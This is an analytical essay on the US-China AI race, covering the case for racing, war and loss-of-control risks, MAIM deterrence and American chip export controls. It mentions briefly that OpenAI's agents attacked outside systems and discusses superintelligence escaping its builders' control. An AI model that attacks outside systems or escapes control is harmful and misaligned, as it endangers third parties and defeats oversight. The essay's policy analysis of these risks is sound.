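The United States leaves more to its companies. The AI Action Plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and discourages states from passing AI rules. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. American companies may test their models more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 suggested as a partial explanation for their lead. But OpenAI failed to prevent its agents from attacking outside systems.

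A Chinese project could lose control of its AI, but this evidence gives little reason to assume that it would be far more reckless than an American one. Liang and Wu both look forward to the AI self-improvement that alarms Amodei. Wu raised the question of how people would coexist with superintelligence and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." Chinese developers also compete fiercely with one another, and they have so few chips that they may be reluctant to use many for safety research. Rendall and colleagues argue that unsafe AGI is quicker to build than safe AGI, so any company trying to catch up would be tempted to build the unsafe kind.

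As the follower, China has the advantage of being able to learn from the leader's accidents. Beijing could also stop its companies faster than Washington could stop American ones, since it already decides which models they may release and has held up their purchases of foreign chips. That power would help only if officials recognised the danger in time, and AI Plus does not yet include loss of control among the risks they are to look for.

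## Why do many argue that the United States must lead?

The case for American leadership does not require China to be racing toward superintelligence today. It rests on what could happen if China got there first. The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI can give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Someone will build AI that powerful soon.
3. A Chinese government with that advantage would do lasting harm.
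4. American effort changes who gets there first.

If all four are true, the United States should race, unless racing is more dangerous than losing. *Against racing to AGI* defines racing as making speed the main goal of AI policy. A country that races avoids anything that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued at length that the United States must lead in AI. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project in the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk. The commission expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It judged the two countries "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology, as The Decoder reported in *US Congress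 pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) made the argument more cautiously, adding that democracies also need limits on what they do with AI.

The Trump administration wants the same outcome but doesn't always give the same reasons. The president ordered an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials have often used such language to mean a commercial contest, which either country could win without being able to dominate the other. Trump has gone further, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note.

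### Would powerful AI give a decisive advantage?

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Aschenbrenner argues that such copies would work on new weapons day and night and could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce drones and missile interceptors in enormous numbers.

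Aschenbrenner's historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

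This comparison works for a long lead but not for the current one. If a century of progress took a decade, military technology would advance ten years in every calendar year:

2-year lead × 10 = 20 years of military progress

5-month lead × 10 = 50 months, or about four years

A two-year lead would therefore give the United States roughly the coalition's advantage over Iraq. But the best Chinese models are only about five months behind, which would translate into a gap of about four years in weapons, a far less decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner responds that progress could become even faster during an intelligence explosion, a very rapid form of recursive self-improvement. A lead of months might then be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's forces before any factory had built a new weapon.

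China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in capability and could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. If the improvement were gradual, other countries could keep up or interfere in time. Aschenbrenner suggests three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage the weapons, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that nuclear powers could thwart such methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues think people may be as badly placed to judge this as gorillas are to predict how humans would defeat them.

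That uncertainty should make a leader cautious about attacking, and it might deter even a president who has a decisive advantage. A disarming strike has to succeed almost completely, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance.

Military power also requires more than a lead in AI models. A country has to turn designs into working weapons, manufacture them in quantity and train forces to use them. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, doubt that countries can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. *Against racing to AGI* draws on their work to argue that having many of the right weapons may matter more than having the best AI. China leads in industrial robots, so it might build an American design faster than the United States could.

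Hacking is the main exception, because cyberattacks don't require factories. The American lead in hacking also looked large in July's tests of Kimi K3. But states with strong hackers have rarely used cyberattacks to do severe, targeted damage to an enemy, even in wartime. Superhuman hackers might do much better, though a defender whose AI is only months behind could find and fix many of the same weaknesses.

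Critics of the race also object that no single invention would win it. *Against racing to AGI* imagines AI progress as a series of numbered levels, where AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the leader would have to get far ahead and stay there. An intelligence explosion could create such a gap, but it would also make the AI harder to control, and a government that lost control of its AI could not use its lead.

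Getting far ahead is harder still when knowledge leaks. Security specialists rank AI companies on a five-level scale, and only those at the top level could withstand the most determined attacks by a powerful state. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* put the leading companies at level two or three. Aschenbrenner agrees that stealing from them would be easy and writes that someone could explain the key methods "in a one-hour call". He proposes locking down the laboratories, but even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. China would gain less from a theft if it lacked the compute to run many copies of a stolen model, but the theft could still wipe out much of a five-month lead in a day.

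A decisive strategic advantage is therefore possible, but being first would not guarantee it. It is most plausible if the leader is years ahead, or if AI research speeds up so much that a lead of months amounts to years of progress and the leader can keep its methods secret and its models under control.

### Will someone build it soon?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away but might take considerably longer. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that forecasts have since shortened quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Because AI is already speeding up AI research, it would be unwise to assume that powerful AI is decades away.

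Only a few rich states and their companies could supply the chips and data centres that the first superintelligence would need. In practice, "someone will build it" means that either the United States or China will. The US government controls whether the United States builds it and can influence whether China does, so there is reason to doubt that the technology will arrive whatever any government does.

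Supporters of racing can reply that restraint would not last. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could have afforded to build a frontier model, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed, so more groups will be able to build one. This is a good reason to doubt that a halt by two countries could last forever, but it does not show that a third country would build superintelligence within a few years.

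### Would Chinese dominance be worse than American dominance?

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials may leak, and generals may stage a coup. Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and surveillance systems could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who have never said so openly. Personalised propaganda could then change their minds. Aschenbrenner adds that robotic soldiers and police programmed for perfect obedience would end coups and popular revolts, so a dictatorship might never fall.

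Amodei and Aschenbrenner both point to the Chinese government's record of detaining Uyghurs on a vast scale, crushing Hong Kong's freedoms and threatening Taiwan. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger of this kind because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Aschenbrenner writes that nobody knows which values are right, so people should protect the systems that let a society notice and correct its mistakes. His argument does not rely on Americans having better values.

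But this case mixes repression inside China with domination of other countries. Beijing would not need to lead in AI to use it against its own people. A model a year behind the frontier might be enough to monitor them, and Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China. An American lead would do little to prevent it. A lead might prevent coercion abroad, though the evidence on that threat is less clear. Taiwan has strong reasons to fear China, but Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what Beijing intends. A government can be brutal at home without trying to rule the world, although a decisive advantage might create ambitions it does not have now.

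American dominance would also have dangers. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether in a company, a military programme or the White House, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman warn that this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of dangers and AI companies fourth. He writes that AI tools take so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from using its army and intelligence services against its own citizens. Some democracies are already weakening those safeguards.

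The Decoder applied this concern to Amodei's own company, Anthropic. It noted that Anthropic supplies Claude to classified networks through partners including Palantir, and that US immigration authorities use Palantir's software to track down migrants. The article concluded that products meant to defend democracy against foreign autocrats could strengthen autocracy at home.

American dominance would probably still be better than Chinese dominance. The United States has competitive elections, independent courts and rival centres of power in Congress, the states and the companies, which offer more chances to stop an abuse or reverse a mistake. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance is preferable as long as the country stays liberal and democratic, but they worry that a rushed, secret project would make it less so before the race was over.

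How much better an American lead would be than a Chinese one depends on who is in charge and how much power AI gives them. The difference is large if American institutions can restrain whoever controls the AI, and much smaller if they can't. It disappears if nobody controls the AI, because a misaligned American system could be as deadly as a Chinese one. If no country gains a decisive advantage, a Chinese lead would be a serious but recoverable setback for the United States.

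### Can American effort decide who is first?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He noted that in a decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He expected Beijing to mount an all-out effort once it understood what was at stake, and he wanted Washington to start first. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had predicted a security-minded response, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed.

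The case for racing is strongest in a close contest, where China would win only if the United States slowed down. If China were many years behind, the United States could slow down and still be first. If China were sure to catch up through theft, more American research would mainly give it more to steal. With a five-month gap, American effort could decide the outcome, though it is unclear how quickly Chinese developers would progress without American models to learn from.

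American work on better models also helps China, because each new model shows Chinese developers which methods work and gives them something to distil. Effort spent on protecting weights and research secrets does not have this side effect, so it could do more for the American lead than the same effort spent on speed. Aschenbrenner considered poor security the main way the United States was wasting its lead.

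American racing can also provoke China. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as a reason for restraint, but sets aside the question of what the United States should do if China were certain to race regardless. This is a significant gap, because the strongest supporters of racing believe something close to this. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States should plan on facing a full Chinese effort.

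### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the main premises behind the race, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that such a race would probably end badly even for the country in front. To win, that country would have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own political system.

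**War** becomes more likely because the country that is behind has a reason to attack. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, Chinese leaders might consider a limited strike on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than waiting. They could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope the conflict stayed small. American advocates have given them reasons to worry. Amodei wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In one war game about an AI race, players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

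Katzke and Futerman see three ways for Washington to avoid this danger, and none of them helps the case for racing. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be very hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean the race was dangerously close. Espionage creates a similar problem, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the model, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

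AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* compares this with the nuclear arms race. The atomic bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but the competition that followed led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of that crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and even.

Rendall and colleagues share the concern but give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. A visible intelligence explosion or a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories would make an attack more likely. Even without a deliberate attack, a race could give leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis and tempt a weaker country to let AI control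 its nuclear weapons.

**Loss of control** would be worse if superintelligence were as powerful as the racers believe, because an AI that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to check whether methods of control still work. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a company under too much competitive pressure to stop.

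The last danger is **concentrated power**. Even if a democracy wins the race and keeps its AI under control, the few people who direct that AI could use it to end democratic rule.

Supporters of racing make a good argument that building advanced AI helps make it safe. Researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying it, and strong models can help with the work. A country that is far enough ahead can also slow down without being overtaken. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that he still worried about racing, but that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Aschenbrenner calls the safety margin that a lead provides "room to maneuver". He would use part of the lead to work on alignment, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

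That would be difficult now by Aschenbrenner's own numbers. He hoped for a lead of about two years and warned that a two-month lead would leave no margin. The current lead is about five months, so a six-month delay would use it up. The plan could work if export controls, better security or faster AI research widened the gap. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan needs a government willing to give up part of its lead for safety.

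Aschenbrenner also calls a safety treaty, the alternative to racing, "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He argues that the arms agreements of the 1980s were more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating could not have overturned the balance.

Katzke and Futerman answer that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that neither built superintelligence, but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is therefore the best response to a rival that holds back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The two governments therefore need a way to check on each other.

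Which of these games applies depends on how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence to be. A president confident of controlling it might prefer sole possession to mutual restraint, which would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a worried government would build it. Suppose that American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it, but they would stop if they thought China's chance was below 10%.

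The Manhattan Trap is therefore a strong objection to an all-out race for military dominance, which Aschenbrenner and the commission proposed. It is a much weaker objection to the view that the United States should stay somewhat ahead in a technology expected to be important but not decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But people who don't expect AI to be decisive also have less reason to fear a Chinese lead.

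### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed using the threat of attack as a deterrent. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each major power would make clear that it would sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The sabotage would start covertly, then move to open cyberattacks, with the bombing of data centres only as a last resort. If everyone expected this response, nobody would make the attempt. The three men thought this would cost less, and be less likely to fail, than trying to win a race.

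Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the United States could try to prevent Chinese dominance in AI without seeking dominance itself, though advocates of racing usually combine the two aims. It would still need to monitor Chinese developers and be able to disrupt their work. Without frontier AI of its own, it might struggle to break into networks defended by Chinese AI, so its threat to disrupt Chinese projects would depend more on missiles.

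*Against racing to AGI* finds the idea worth studying but doubts it would last. Saboteurs can damage a large data centre, but they cannot stop researchers from finding better algorithms. As training became cheaper and easier to spread over many sites, there would be fewer obvious targets. Better defences could also make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving a physical attack on a nuclear power as the only option. One side might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden model was being trained there.

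The arrangement also needs all sides to believe in it in advance. During the Cold War, each superpower knew roughly what a nuclear attack would look like. Countries have not agreed on which training run would be unacceptable, and the answer would change as algorithms improved. Countries might also train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre a foreign enemy, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes loss of control more likely.

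MAIM could still buy time for safety research and negotiation, and a race carries a risk of war too. *Against racing to AGI* does not settle whether MAIM or a race would be more likely to lead to a nuclear conflict. Supporters of racing can point out that a country can face MAIM without endorsing it. Aschenbrenner himself expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. He wanted to offer China a deal once an American victory was clear, partly to prevent a desperate attack. But China would have the strongest reason to attack just before the victory became clear.

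### The effect on regulation at home

The idea of a race also affects how the United States governs its own companies. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules now in the hope of winning first and dealing with the consequences later. His *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this reasoning through American politics. In January 2025 Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI because its "onerous" requirements would threaten American leadership. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law. OpenAI and Google both used national security to argue against separate state rules. Around the time of the commission's proposal, Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025)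 described a bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. Beijing's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Each country can then cite the other's leniency to justify its own.

The sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, if rules slow developers down a lot and if the extra speed makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three claims. He notes that the gap between American and Chinese test scores fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentages make the two countries look closer than they are, but a lead of months is still short compared with the time it takes to rebuild a regulator. Some of his evidence that good rules can help an industry comes from environmental law. That evidence is less persuasive for AI, because a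 carmaker can take years to adapt to a new standard and still prosper, while an AI company could lose its whole lead in that time.

How much a rule reduces the American lead depends largely on what it covers. Safety tests before public release delay sales, but they do little to reduce the lead because a company can still use the model in its own research. Limits on that internal use would reduce the lead more, because they would slow the development of the next model, but they would also do more to prevent loss of control.

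## What do export controls achieve, and at what cost?

Export controls have kept Chinese developers short of compute, but the American lead in models is still only about five months. The controls had large gaps. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country, and smugglers carried others into China. Washington has now restricted these rentals, so 2027 will be a much better test of whether a shortage of chips can hold China back. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027.

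### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence, and for which countries and buyers. It sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so:

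1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, as do exports of some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, low enough to avoid the licence requirement. But TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip reads its memory, and the H20's memory was faster than that of the far more powerful H100. That made the H20 good at running trained models, which depends heavily on memory speed.

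Exporters can still sell goods that require a licence if BIS approves their application. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which nearly always means refusal, and others case by case. It can therefore change what China receives by changing how it reviews applications, without changing the threshold. BIS also keeps the Entity List of companies it considers a risk to national security. Suppliers need a licence to send these companies American technology, often including goods that other buyers could get without one.

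The restrictions on chipmaking equipment are the foundation of the system. ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States make most of the world's advanced equipment. Every advanced chip factory needs American technology, so Washington claims authority over the chips these factories make, even if a foreign company designs and makes them abroad. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, explained this legal basis in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. The first Trump administration used this authority in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and the Biden administration then applied it to all of China.

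### From October 2022 to the H200

BIS introduced the country-wide controls on AI chips and equipment in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. McGuire recalls that some officials were certain that more compute would keep producing better models, while he thought this was a strong possibility. They agreed that the policy was worth its cost whether or not it did.

Nvidia redesigned its products after each new rule. The 2022 threshold covered only powerful chips that could also exchange data quickly with one another, so Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips and sold China the H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for V3 and R1 (Jin, Kunievsky et al., 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). BIS dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

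The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, leaving Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. It announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in July it reversed its decision on the H20. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. McGuire called this record "incoherent" and estimated that H200 sales could give China about as much computing capacity each year as its own factories could make.

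From January 2026, BIS reviewed H200 applications individually. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. Beijing held up purchases at first, but Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped these shipments. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

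### Smuggling and rented chips

More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips. DeepSeek, by comparison, has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips.

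The evidence comes partly from private sources and partly from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some difference is normal because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country of origin. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures but an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

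Prices are better evidence. The goods that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server, which strongly suggests that AI servers take this route. This does not confirm the 1.5-gigawatt total, though, and China could legally import some AI chips.

The penalties for smuggling have not stopped the trade but seem to have made it expensive. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for $2.8 million on the black market in November, and that the price was rising.

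Developers could legally rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. BIS advised in 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. McGuire pointed out in 2026 that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

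There was once a reasonable argument for letting Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips remotely, because a cloud company can cut off a customer but Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold. The argument works only if the cloud company knows who the customer is, and Chinese developers could rent through front companies. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began to map these rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it had trained partly on rented chips. By early November Nvidia had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners abroad.

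The Commerce Department can be slow to add companies to the Entity List, as it was with Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had supplied restricted compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group relays reports that the department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed listing the company for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. On 23 November BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia, with a presumption of denial for any export-controlled American goods.

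The Entity List notice for Megaspeed and six other companies cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. BIS can therefore act on suspicion, which makes the list quicker to use than a prosecution. But BIS has to name each company, and a smuggler can set up a new one.

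### The rule of November 2026

A week before the Megaspeed listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that covers renting in general. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), took effect on 19 November and has three main parts.

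**Remote access.** An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to a Chinese company. Companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo count too. The threshold is 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips involved:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H200 chips

That is less than 4% of DeepSeek's stock. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for experiments, but not enough in one place for a frontier training run. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one. The rule also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through one in Singapore. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future supplies.

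BIS now requires a licence to export advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. BIS also threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

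Chipmakers and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer, or there are accepted grounds for treating it as something else. The new rule reduces those grounds for designers from countries to which AI chip exports require a licence. This should make it harder for a Chinese designer to use an advanced factory in a third country.

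The rule had an immediate effect. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects, as Nanos and colleagues recount. Companies have since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by SemiAnalysis's count, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The controls still have several loopholes. The remote-access licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, but the same chips can train a language model, so a data centre would have to check what its customers were doing. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A developer could also spread its work over several unconnected sites and stay below the threshold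 at each. This would work poorly for training a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for running copies of a finished one. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train their models at home and run them overseas.

BIS will also review applications for remote access case by case, with no presumption of denial. It could later let Chinese companies rent large amounts of compute from American clouds by approving more licences, without changing the rule.

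### How much have the controls slowed China?

In July 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) expected the US-China gap in AI capability to widen as chip controls increasingly held China back. The gap has not widened so far. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and Kimi K3 trailed by about five. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted McGuire on the podcast, supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them when DeepSeek produced strong models despite them.

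McGuire replies that nobody expected the controls to stop China at once. A determined company can find enough chips when a leading model needs relatively few, but each generation needs more, so staying six months behind becomes more expensive. He notes that Chinese developers consistently describe compute as their main constraint. China has plenty of electricity and usually builds quickly, and he has "no doubt" that without the controls it would have built some of the world's largest data centres.

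The shortage has reduced China's compute much more than its models' capability. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, the United States has at least six times as much compute as Chinese companies can use. A country with a sixth of the compute can stay close behind partly because copying a known method takes fewer experiments than discovering it. American compute is also split among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers.

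The loopholes make it hard to judge the policy from results so far. Kimi K3 shows that a Chinese company can build a strong model with access to rented Nvidia chips, but it is little evidence of what the company could do without them. Nobody knows how small the American lead would be if China had been free to buy whatever it wanted. The controls could have preserved most of the lead without widening it.

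McGuire thinks a lead of 18 to 24 months would be too long for China to offset by adopting AI faster. The controls are far from producing a lead that long, and would do so only if the cost of frontier training keeps rising faster than China's supply of chips.

### Can China make enough chips itself?

Huawei is far behind Nvidia in both the quality and quantity of its chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, on sale since 2026, still trails the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

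The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates what this means for total output. Even with very generous assumptions about the number of chips Huawei can make, its share of Nvidia's total computing power falls:

| Year | Huawei chips assumed | Computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

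In this calculation, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, starting from a 2025 figure that is double the highest public estimate. Huawei still falls further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia sells more chips and its chips improve faster.

China's chip industry is growing despite the controls. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, reported monthly capacity equivalent to 1.12 million eight-inch wafers at the end of September, up about 10% in a year, according to Tao. Most of that capacity has little to do with frontier AI. Xiang Ligang, the telecoms analyst, told the same newspaper that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck. The controls on finished chips therefore depend on the controls on equipment, because if China could buy ASML's best machines, a ban on Nvidia's chips would eventually lose its effect.

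Critics say the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to prevent. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls bought time but pushed Chinese companies into building a parallel industry free of Western influence. Developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead and help improve its software. Tao reports that an open-source project already lists support for DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Ascend systems. Another analyst told the paper that a long halt in H200 sales would speed up the switch to domestic chips.

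This objection is plausible in the long run but weaker for the next few years. Huawei is currently limited mainly by how many good chips Chinese factories can make, not by a lack of customers, and extra demand cannot quickly raise output if the factories lack the right machines. Until that changes, an Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to the country's compute instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Beijing also held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 even after Washington had approved them, which suggests that sales would not end its drive for self-reliance.

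### Deny or sell?

The two sides of this debate disagree about how suddenly AI will become decisive. Anthropic argued in April 2025 that the first country to build powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps by 2027, and that "the strategic window for export controls is now". If recursive self-improvement is near, a chip shortage in China over the next two years could matter more than anything its factories achieve in the 2030s. Amodei's support for pacing AI development has added a second reason for controls. He believes that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and denying China chips is a way to slow it without its consent.

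Huang sees recursive self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI. On that view, there is no short window to protect, and controls would mainly push China to replace American hardware with its own. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia and Anthropic both have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia would gain sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese models for customers and with Chinese buyers for chips.

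Rhodium Group modelled both policies. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the largest American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium compares all AI compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese companies, under two assumptions about Chinese chip production.

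| American advantage in compute | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese output | 2030, strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The advantage in the first row peaks at seven times and then declines. Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 advantage from six times to 12 times.

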